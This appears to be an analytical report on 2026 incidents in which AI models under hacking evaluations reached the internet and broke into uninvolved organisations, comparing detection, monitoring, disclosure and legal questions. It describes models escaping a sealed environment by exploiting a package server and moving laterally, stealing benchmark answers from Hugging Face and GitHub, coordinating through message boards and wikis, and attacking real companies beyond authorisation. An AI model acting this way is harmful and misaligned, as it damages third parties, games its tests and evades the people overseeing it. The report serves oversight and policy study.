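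The institute says that its general security monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. Tor traffic is unusually conspicuous, and Mythos 5 might have gone unnoticed for longer if it had used only ordinary web connections, which the institute had allowed. At Irregular, where the developers say the tests were supposed to be offline, even ordinary connections would have stood out.

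The difference in speed is still large. The table compares the institute's case with the cases at Irregular that have approximate public dates. The date of Meta's break-in comes from EconoTimes, and the date of discovery is when Irregular reportedly told its customers.

| Case | When it happened | When it was discovered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days |
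| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Early July | Late July | About 3 weeks |
| Google, Gemini | May | Late July | About 2 to 3 months |
| Anthropic, earliest of the July disclosures | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months |

Meta's delay is the shortest of the cases at Irregular, but probably more because of timing than supervision. The break-in happened only a few weeks before Anthropic's search led to the other discoveries.

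Testers cannot rely on the victims to detect a breach either. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that Hugging Face detected OpenAI's models on its own and began containing them before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The organisations that Anthropic reached, however, had noticed nothing.

Monitoring the network has limits when a test needs some outside access. ComplexDiscovery describes a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in which the tester had blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable for software maintenance. The model downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answers. A monitor that treated GitHub as permitted would not have flagged the download. OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in the service that supplied software packages to their sealed environment.

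An alert may also come too late. Opus 4.7 was attacking the real company within about 30 actions of finding it, so an alert read the next morning would not have helped. The monitor has to cut the connection or end the run by itself. If Meta is right that Muse Spark's internet access was inadvertent, such a monitor would very probably have exposed the fault, but it would have protected the victim only if it had acted quickly enough.

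The US government now recommends this approach in voluntary guidance published in October by NIST, NSA and CISA, its agencies for technical standards, electronic intelligence and cyber defence. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), advises limiting a model's network access to a strict list of approved destinations where possible, and routing any traffic that a test needs through a monitored gateway. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI in general.) The agencies also tell testers to expect models to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to build ways of stopping the models quickly.

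### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's changes are the most specific. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules, which it says it also follows. Tests run without internet access by default. A monitor that knows the scope of the exercise must continuously check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and a violation must end the run and alert a person. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester will first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the permitted scope.

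OpenAI's August promises were broader, covering how it identifies high-risk tests, how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how testers should notify it of incidents. It also planned to bring together other laboratories, testers and national AI institutes. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced stronger containment, including offline environments, for its internal training and testing, so it is unclear what has changed at its outside testers.

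The UK AI Security Institute promised to control internet access more tightly, use monitoring that can block actions during a test, and reassess how it designs tests. On 1 October, the institute reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had done all three and could resume most of its testing. In its August statement, Meta promised a retrospective but no changes to its testing.

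Irregular said it had disabled the affected exercise and reviewed the relevant logs. It promised several layers of detection, much more manual review of what models do, and an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also called manual review insufficient "though still necessary", which is consistent with promising more of it, although The Record saw a possible contradiction. Irregular did not say how many transcripts people would read or how it would choose them.

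Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found no dates in the post, no named people responsible for the changes, and no criteria an outsider could use to check them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he told The Record. He also objected to how Irregular counted the incidents, and pointed out that rechecking company names before each run helps only if the real domain appeared after Irregular had designed the exercise.

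The institute did better by Woodward's standard because it named its three changes in August and reported on them in October. Anthropic's rules are concrete enough for a tester to follow, but the public cannot see whether testers follow them. Irregular's customers may know more about its plans than it has published, since they have to decide whether to use it again.

Irregular planned to set out fuller proposals in a white paper. In early August, its spokesperson described the paper in The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* as a guide to containing models and running hacking tests securely. OpenAI said it would take part in the project. In its own post, Irregular said the paper would be open to all and would discuss standards for internet access in pre-release tests, but gave no publication date.

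Web searches in early December 2026 found no published version, so what testers and developers will be asked to do is unknown. Anthropic and the institute have meanwhile set their own policies on the document's main question. Anthropic's default is no internet access, and the institute now requires its staff to justify each exception.

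## Whether Meta's case was a third incident or part of one

The new testing rules address several different failures, which news coverage in early August had combined into a single count of companies. The headline of Osmonbekov's Fortune article called Meta the third major AI laboratory to admit that its agents had "gone rogue". TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026) used similar wording. The first two were OpenAI and Anthropic.

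"Third" was correct on 6 August as a count of companies, but the headlines implied that the same thing had happened three times. Osmonbekov warned in the article that the incidents "aren't identical", but mentioned only a similarity, that they all happened during testing rather than in use by customers.

### The order of disclosure

The table lists the disclosures in the order the companies made or confirmed them. OpenAI's 4 August announcement has two rows because it covered two testers.

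| Date (2026) | Developer | Tester | How the models reached the internet | Victims as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | OpenAI itself | They broke through a barrier | Hugging Face, and later four accounts on four other services |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Irregular | Open connection | Three organisations |
| 4 August | OpenAI | Irregular | Open connection | One website |
| 4 August | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | The tester allowed it | No break-in reported |
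| 5 August | Meta | Irregular | Open connection | One company |
| 18 September | Google | Irregular | Open connection | Three companies |

Anthropic added a fourth case at Irregular in September, the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The companies did not disclose the break-ins in the order they happened. If EconoTimes is right about the date, Meta's is the latest known break-in at Irregular, although OpenAI has not dated its own. A subheading in Constantin's article places all four companies' incidents in May, but that date is established only for Google's.

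### How the Hugging Face breach differed

The first row of the table describes a different kind of event. OpenAI (2026) says it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, the benchmark on which Muse Spark 1.1 later did poorly. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left its filters off. The test environment had no direct internet access, and its only link to the outside was a server that fetched and stored software packages for the models to install.

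The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, Artifactory. They then moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network, gaining more privileges, until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to ExploitGym. They found a way to run commands on Hugging Face's servers using stolen passwords or keys and further unknown flaws, and they took the solutions from its live database.

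In *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, the programmer Willison (2026) summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction, in which the attack lasted five days. The models ran it from a machine at another company, Modal, where a customer had left a service open to anyone. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read from the other two.

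Nothing published about Meta's case resembles this. Meta and Irregular both say the connection was open, so Muse Spark had no barrier to get past. It scored low on ExploitGym, so it would probably have failed to get past a barrier like OpenAI's.

The models' purpose in the Hugging Face case also differed, at least from the cases at Irregular that have published details. OpenAI's models went to Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. In the name-collision case, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacked a real site because they mistook it for the target or part of the exercise. Muse Spark's purpose is unknown.

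OpenAI's models also worked together. Osmonbekov reports that OpenAI's researchers said the models had used an internal message board to help each other before the breach. In each of Anthropic's runs, one copy of Claude worked alone. Meta mentioned only one model and did not discuss coordination.

Willison suspects that the Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was still training a model, because OpenAI's later timeline begins with a training run on 7 May. In its July account, OpenAI said the breach happened during an evaluation. Willison admits to knowing little about how such training works in practice, but if he is right, the breach is even less comparable to a pre-release test by an outside firm.

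In each case, a developer or tester had removed safeguards for a hacking test, and a model entered the systems of an organisation that had not agreed to take part. The cases can reasonably be grouped as evidence that such tests endanger outsiders, but only the Hugging Face breach is evidence that models can break out of a sealed environment.

### Irregular's claim that there was one issue

Leaving Hugging Face aside, the cases at Irregular could be counted as one incident or several. Irregular treats all the disclosures after Anthropic's as one issue from "a single evaluation scenario". When Google confirmed its case in September, a spokesperson for the firm told Sabin that the same security issues had caused it. Constantin accepted this view under the heading "One incident, four announcements".

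The computer scientist Alan Woodward thought Irregular had contradicted itself. Elsewhere in the post, the firm linked internet access to many recent incidents at multiple organisations. "Both cannot be true," Woodward told The Record. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident."

The first of those two sentences is too strong, because Irregular's statements could both be true if they refer to different sets of cases. The claim about a single issue covers what its own customers had disclosed. The remark about many incidents, made in a call for industry-wide standards, could include the Hugging Face breach and the UK AI Security Institute's test, neither of which took place in Irregular's environment.

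Woodward's second sentence is right. Different models, in separate runs months apart, broke into the systems of several organisations. One mistake at Irregular may have made all the break-ins possible, but each still required a model to attack and affected a particular victim. Counting them as one incident is reasonable in a review of Irregular's procedures, but it poorly describes what the models did or what happened to the victims.

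The conflict with Anthropic's account also remains, because an open connection that affected four exercises cannot have originated in one of them. Irregular's own wording is inconsistent too. The firm wrote that internet access controls had caused "most of the issues we've discovered", which implies several issues and at least one other cause.

Irregular may have used "issue" to mean only the name collision, which came from a single exercise and fits OpenAI's disclosure. The claim would then leave out most of Anthropic's cases. But if every disclosure after 30 July concerned the name collision, Muse Spark was working on the exercise about the dishonest employee. The statement doesn't indicate which exercise Muse Spark was attempting if "issue" means the open connection.

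Irregular has not explained which it meant. It did not answer The Record's questions about the post.

### How many organisations the models entered

The number of victims counted depends on which reading is correct. The companies' figures for tests at Irregular add up to nine: four for Anthropic, including the January case, three for Google, and one each for OpenAI and Meta. The true number may be lower, because models from different companies may have attacked the same organisation.

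Irregular says that different models targeted the domain in the name-collision case, and that a few of its customers were involved, "as was disclosed by them". OpenAI's description of its own incident matches that case. By then only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents, so if "a few" means at least three, Meta must be one of those customers.

This is the best published evidence that Muse Spark attacked the same domain, but it depends on one loosely used word. The Record criticised the post for vague quantities such as "several" and "a handful". Meta has never mentioned a name collision.

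Anthropic also reports in its later assessment that Claude Opus 4.7 found user accounts on the victim's system with names such as "ctf@example.com", apparently short for capture-the-flag. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. Those instances could have been another company's models, but Opus 4.7 attacked the organisation in four runs, so the accounts may have come from those runs.

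Google's three companies are harder to match to the incidents Irregular described. Google's fictional target also shared a name with a real company, possibly the same one. Irregular described one instance in which a model found publicly posted credentials on a similarly named site, but Google reported two break-ins using credentials from a public repository. At least one of Google's cases therefore seems to be missing from Irregular's post.

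The table shows how the total falls as each possible overlap is added to the one before.

| Assumption | Organisations entered |
|---|---|
| Every company's victims were different | 9 |
| OpenAI's website was also Anthropic's name-collision victim | 8 |
| Meta's victim was that organisation too | 7 |
| One of Google's three was that organisation too | 6 |

The second row is likely, and the third and fourth are possible but unconfirmed. The table assumes that Anthropic's January victim was not one of its three from July, which Anthropic implies but does not state.

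The companies' figures may also be too low, depending on what counts as a victim. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published ran on 15 outside systems, but Anthropic counted only the company whose credentials the model stole and used. The other systems were probably security firms' scanners too, so leaving them out is defensible, but their owners didn't know where the code came from.

Irregular could settle most of this by publishing a total, even without naming anyone, but it has not. Its statement that it had no evidence of a breach of "a customer's systems" does not help, because its customers are the AI companies. Woodward thought the statement was probably true but could mislead readers because of where it appeared in the post.

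### What "hacked", "escaped" and "rogue" imply

Most headlines about Meta accurately used the word "hacked". Meta confirmed that its model had exploited a vulnerability in someone else's service, and nobody has suggested that the owner agreed to it. But the word doesn't imply much skill or explain how the model got online. The summary of *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) gave the cause as a "blunder" by Meta's testing partner.

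"Escaped" is a stronger claim, because it suggests that the model overcame a barrier meant to contain it. Six weeks later, the same journalist used that word for Google's case in the headline of Moon (2026), *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, although the summary below it attributes the case to a misconfiguration. Fortune had made the same mistake in July with Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. Two of Anthropic's models did take extra steps to get online, so the description is slightly less wrong for them, but they didn't defeat any barrier. Constantin's phrase for the cases at Irregular, "a sandbox failure rather than an escape", is more accurate.

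People who advise businesses were confused too. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told Osmonbekov that models hacking their way out of secured environments had made chief executives pay closer attention to the risks. Only OpenAI's models had hacked their way out of a secured environment, on their way to Hugging Face.

"Rogue" is the hardest of the three words to judge because it has two common meanings. It can mean that a model pursued its own aims, which the published evidence doesn't support for any of the break-ins. That includes the one at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. It can also mean that a model went beyond what anyone had authorised. All the models did that, although some had been given false information about their surroundings.

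Some observers rejected the word "incident" altogether. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) recounts their argument that testers should not be surprised when a model told to hack hacks real systems. In The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, similarly defended the models, saying they had done what the tests required. That defence is too generous, because Irregular itself wrote that models had attacked the real domain without any instruction to do so.

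TechSpot and Fortune both wrote that Meta had "admitted" its model went rogue, but Meta did not say this in its published statement. It attributed the internet access to Irregular and described what the model did next without judging it. Whether "rogue" suits Muse Spark depends on what the model understood when it attacked, which Meta has not disclosed.

Some coverage understated what the models had done. The New York Times wrote that in one of Anthropic's three cases the model had chosen not to pursue an attack. According to Anthropic, that model broke into a company's application before it stopped.

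### How incident databases recorded the case

Two public databases list Meta's case as a separate incident. The AI Incident Database lists Meta as the developer and a deployer of the system, and Irregular as another deployer. These roles fit the evidence, since Meta made the model and Irregular ran the test.

The database dates the incident to 5 August, the day Meta confirmed the break-in. If the model attacked in early July, that date is about a month late, which makes it less useful for judging whether such incidents are becoming more frequent. Attacks disclosed around the same time could wrongly appear to have happened around the same time.

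The other record is in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The site labels most of the text in *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The record presents the model's name, Muse Spark 1.1, and the changes to the victim's systems as facts, although in August both details came from one anonymous source.

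The monitor classifies the case as an incident, in which harm occurred, rather than a hazard, in which harm is only possible. The unauthorised access justifies that classification, but the entry also cites "disruption of operations", which no published account of Meta's case describes.

Listing the case separately is not wrong in either entry, because the victim and the model differ from those in at least some of the other cases. But a researcher who counts such entries is counting disclosures, so four companies' announcements about one faulty environment could be counted as four incidents and Anthropic's three break-ins as one.

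### Disclosures after Meta's

Willison began a running list of these cases on 5 August and included earlier posts from July. Its stated subject is real attacks that happen by accident while a laboratory tests a model's hacking ability, but several later entries don't fit that description.

In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis to exchange thousands of messages while working on a web research benchmark. Three of the same researchers then reported that in May, OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Google confirmed the Gemini break-ins on 18 September.

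Three more cases appeared in October. An OpenAI executive told the Australian parliament that the company had added monitoring after a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The monitoring lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts. Anthropic disclosed activity by its agents on websites it did not name. Sources told The New York Times that these agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website.

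Of these later cases, only Google's is known to have involved Irregular. The newest entry on Willison's list dates from 10 October 2026.

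## Whether Meta told the public, the victim and Congress enough

Irregular told Google and Meta in late July that their models had broken into real companies, and neither developer told the public until a news outlet had the story. Meta confirmed its break-in within days, while Google took about seven weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic published their cases at Irregular without any known pressure from the press. Meta's timing therefore falls between Google's and that of the other two, but Meta published the least detail of the four.

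### How the disclosures compare

The table covers OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the cases at Irregular that the four companies made public between July and September. "Late July" is when Irregular's spokesperson told Sabin that the firm had notified the laboratories.

| Case | Who found it | Developer knew | Public knew | Press first? | Notice to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | The victim | July | July | No, the victim spoke first | Already knew |
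| Anthropic | Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July | No | From Anthropic, which had not reached one of the three by 30 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular | Irregular | 29 July | 4 August | No | Yes, but OpenAI does not say from whom |
| Meta | Irregular | Late July | 5 August | Yes | Yes, according to Irregular |
| Google | Irregular | Late July | 18 September | Yes | From Google |

Meta was not unusually slow to confirm the break-in. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July. If Irregular then warned Meta by the end of the month, Meta took five to nine days, compared with six days each for Anthropic and OpenAI.

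The companies differ more in what they published. Anthropic named two of its three models, counted the runs and described each attack, then released a transcript and a long reassessment. OpenAI is a fairer comparison for Meta, because it also learned of its case from Irregular and relied on Irregular's investigation. OpenAI did not name its model or count the runs, but it gave the date of Irregular's warning, explained the name collision and disclosed that the models had been told they were offline. Meta's August statement contains none of this, and the retrospective that was supposed to add detail has not appeared.

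The UK AI Security Institute disclosed more than any of Irregular's customers except Anthropic. The Record notes that the institute named the models, numbered the incidents, gave detection times and committed to an independent review. It had an advantage over Meta because it had run the test itself and held all the records. Still, its report shows how much a responsible organisation can publish within weeks.

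### Google's seven weeks of silence

Google felt that the break-ins did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It said this was because Gemini had acted appropriately by stopping when it recognised the companies as real. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Google also said the model had done no damage. Google has not named the victims or the version of Gemini.

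A model's good behavior is a poor reason not to disclose an incident. If developers published only the cases in which they thought a model had behaved badly, researchers couldn't learn how often models stop.

Disclosure also had practical benefits last summer. OpenAI's staff did not realise that their models had broken out until Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts, which led Irregular to warn Meta and Google. Without those two announcements, Irregular might have kept using the faulty environment for months. Google's silence probably did not delay any repair, though, because Irregular had already told its affected customers.

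The silence left the public with a false impression. In August, Irregular said it had waited for "all relevant customers", which suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were the only developers affected. Irregular had told Google weeks earlier, so it knew a fourth developer was affected. It could have left out the word "all" even if it felt bound by confidentiality.

Irregular let each customer decide when to disclose a break-in, as contractors normally do. The public therefore learned of each one only when the model's developer announced it or a journalist found out.

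### What the victims heard

Irregular says in its post that it "ensured that the affected parties were notified", but The Record's article about the post says Irregular did not state whether the victims had been notified. The Record may have overlooked the sentence, or Irregular may have added it later. Irregular does not say who contacted Meta's victim, when, or how much they disclosed.

Google was publicly silent for a long time, but it was clearer than Meta about whether the victims had been told. Heather Adkins said her team at Google had contacted the affected organisations. Meta's August statement mentions Irregular's warning to Meta but no warning to the victim.

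A hacked company needs to know quickly so that it can change stolen passwords and correct altered records. In this case, the company had apparently been exposed for about three weeks before Meta knew, and it is not known how long the company then waited for a warning.

Telling the public early can conflict with telling the victim first. Anthropic wrote that it had notified all three of its victims on 27 July, but also that it was still trying to reach one of them. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reported that one organisation had not been contacted when Anthropic published. Anthropic limited the risk by naming none of the victims.

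The customers whose records Claude Opus 4.7 obtained from one company's database can only find out from that company. No developer had publicly apologised for any of the break-ins by 20 September, according to TechSpot.

### What Meta could safely have said

Meta had good reasons to keep its first statement short. It had known about the break-in for at most nine days, and Irregular's audit was still under way. Early accounts can be wrong. Anthropic, for example, had to withdraw part of its July explanation of how Claude Mythos 5 had behaved.

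Publishing more detail could also have put the victim at risk. A description of the site might have led other attackers to the flaw if the owner had not yet fixed it. Irregular said in September that it had fixed all known issues "on our end", which covers its own systems, not the victim's. If the fictional target shared its name with the victim, publishing that name would have identified the real company.

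But these reasons justify withholding only some facts, such as the victim's name, the nature of the flaw and parts of the transcript. Meta could have given the dates of the run and of Irregular's warning, the model version and the number of runs, and described the safeguards and instructions, without helping an attacker.

Uncertainty is not a strong reason for withholding details either, because a company can label an account as provisional. Anthropic wrote in July that its report reflected its current understanding and that it would update the report if details changed. An open investigation also becomes a weaker reason over time, and by early December Meta had been investigating for four months.

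Meta's secrecy prevents outsiders from checking its claim that its case resembled the others. That matters to any business thinking of giving Muse Spark access to its systems. The victims are especially entitled to an explanation because, as The Record points out, they never consented to being targets.

An independent review, like the one METR agreed to carry out for Anthropic, could give outsiders some assurance while still protecting the victim. Meta has not announced one. Irregular argues that companies should share transcripts only under a framework they have agreed on in advance. That is reasonable, but it does not help with a break-in that has already happened.

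Meta seems to have told some journalists more than it put in its statement. On 10 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that, according to Meta, the model had instructions to hack a fictitious company but broke into a real one whose website used the same name. No other known report says Meta mentioned a shared name. OpenAI had described the same coincidence six days earlier, so the newspaper may have mixed up the two cases.

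If the attribution is correct, it is the best evidence so far that Muse Spark attacked the same organisation as Claude Opus 4.7, which would lower the victim count. With a published account, readers would not have had to piece the case together from single sentences in different newspapers.

### Senator Blunt Rochester's letter

Senator Blunt Rochester's office sent Mark Zuckerberg a list of questions on 7 August, two days after Meta's confirmation, and asked for written answers by 7 September. The main requests were:

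- a description of the test environment, how it was meant to be isolated, and how the misconfiguration gave the model internet access;
- the full instructions given to the model, and whether the task could be solved as designed;
- complete transcripts of the relevant runs, including the model's reasoning;
- a time-stamped account of the incident, with the date on which Meta first detected it and an explanation of why no automated system stopped it;
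- when Meta notified the victim, and whether it had informed any federal agency.

The senator also asked who at Meta can approve running a model with weakened refusals, and whether any Meta model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems before. The question about earlier incidents may matter most to the public, because Anthropic found its January break-in only on a second search, and Meta has not said whether it has searched its past tests.

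The letter's questions include whether Meta had re-run the model from earlier points in the test or varied the conditions to find out why it acted as it did. Anthropic later published experiments of this kind, in September, and the results changed its view of its own models.

Irregular built the test environment and discovered Meta's case, so Meta may have needed Irregular's help to answer the questions about how the environment was isolated and why alarms were missed. Meta could have answered the questions about its approval process, its contact with the victim and its plans without that help.

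A web search in early December 2026 found no published reply from Meta to the senator's letter, though the company may have answered privately. Meta was not legally required to answer a letter from one senator. Congress normally needs a committee subpoena to compel a company to hand over documents.

Irregular's August post and its chief executive's remarks in November have since partly answered the question about the misconfiguration, but the instructions, the transcripts and any contact with federal agencies remain undisclosed. Blunt Rochester used the letter to call for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. The lack of a public answer supports the argument that voluntary disclosure is not enough.

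### Whether the break-in was illegal

A person who deliberately did what these models did would probably have committed a crime. The law is harder to apply here because no person is known to have intended what the models did.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information. The victim had clearly not authorised the access, but Meta and Irregular intended the model to attack a simulated computer that Irregular controlled. A model cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had the necessary intent.

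The tester believed it had permission to attack everything the model could reach, which weakens the argument a prosecutor might make that it intended a break-in and got the wrong target. The case would be much stronger if staff had known that the model was attacking a real company and had let it continue, but no published account suggests this.

British law has a similar gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the offender must know that the access is unauthorised. The offender does not need to have a particular computer in mind, so the mistaken target would be less of an obstacle for a prosecutor, but the missing knowledge would still be one. It is also unclear which country's law would apply, because Meta is American, ComplexDiscovery describes Irregular as based in Tel Aviv, and the victim's location is unknown.

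A civil claim for negligence looks more promising, because the victim would not have to prove intent. The victim would have to show that Meta or Irregular owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and caused it a loss. Leaving a hacking test connected to the internet could well count as such a failure. However, ComplexDiscovery notes that isolation and monitoring are recognised good practice but not yet a settled legal standard for AI tests. American courts also often refuse damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial.

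The hacking statute also lets victims sue, but they would face the same problem of proving intent, and the law expressly excludes claims over negligently designed software.

Meta's contract with Irregular might determine which company ultimately pays, but neither has published the terms. The victim is not a party to it, so an agreement that Irregular bears the cost would not by itself prevent the victim from suing Meta.

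Any such claim would depend heavily on the transcripts. According to ComplexDiscovery, a company that can reasonably expect a lawsuit in an American federal court may have to preserve relevant logs, and the court can sanction the company for losing them. That may oblige Meta and Irregular to keep the records, but not to publish them.

Meta has not said whether the model reached personal information. If it did, data-protection law would matter. In the European Union and Britain, an organisation that controls personal data generally must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This duty would fall first on the victim. A victim that has not noticed the intrusion cannot report it until someone tells them, so a late warning from the tester also delays the warning to the people whose data was exposed. Meta and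 Irregular might have duties of their own if their transcripts contain copied personal data.

AI-specific laws would probably not have forced Meta to disclose the break-in. California's law on advanced models, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack counts as catastrophic only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. According to ComplexDiscovery, a June 2026 federal executive order gives the government early access to advanced models on a voluntary basis and leaves private test environments to the companies.

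No investigation or lawsuit over Meta's break-in is publicly known. The Record reported in mid-August that it was unclear whether police or regulators had opened investigations into any of the cases at Irregular. Neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had informed regulators or whether any victim was considering legal action. Sabin's and TechSpot's September reports on Google's case don't mention any investigations or lawsuits.

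### Later promises on audits and alerts

Meta has since accepted some outside scrutiny. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Meta and five other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The White House announced the deadline on 3 December, under voluntary commitments the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

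An auditor who examined how Meta supervises outside testers might have noticed that nobody was checking whether the test environments were sealed. But the reported terms would not have required Meta to announce the break-in, warn the victim or publish its findings. The scope of the audits will depend on standards that do not exist yet.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security deals more directly with disclosure, because its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic signed it on 9 November, but Meta and Google did not. Meta and Google were also the two companies that confirmed their break-ins at Irregular only after press reports.

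Signing the Paris Call would have changed little in this case. Irregular had already alerted its affected customers by the end of July, so another alert would mainly have helped developers that use other testers. The Paris Call sets no deadlines, so even a wait as long as Google's might have complied. Signatories also promise to alert each other, but not the victim or the public.
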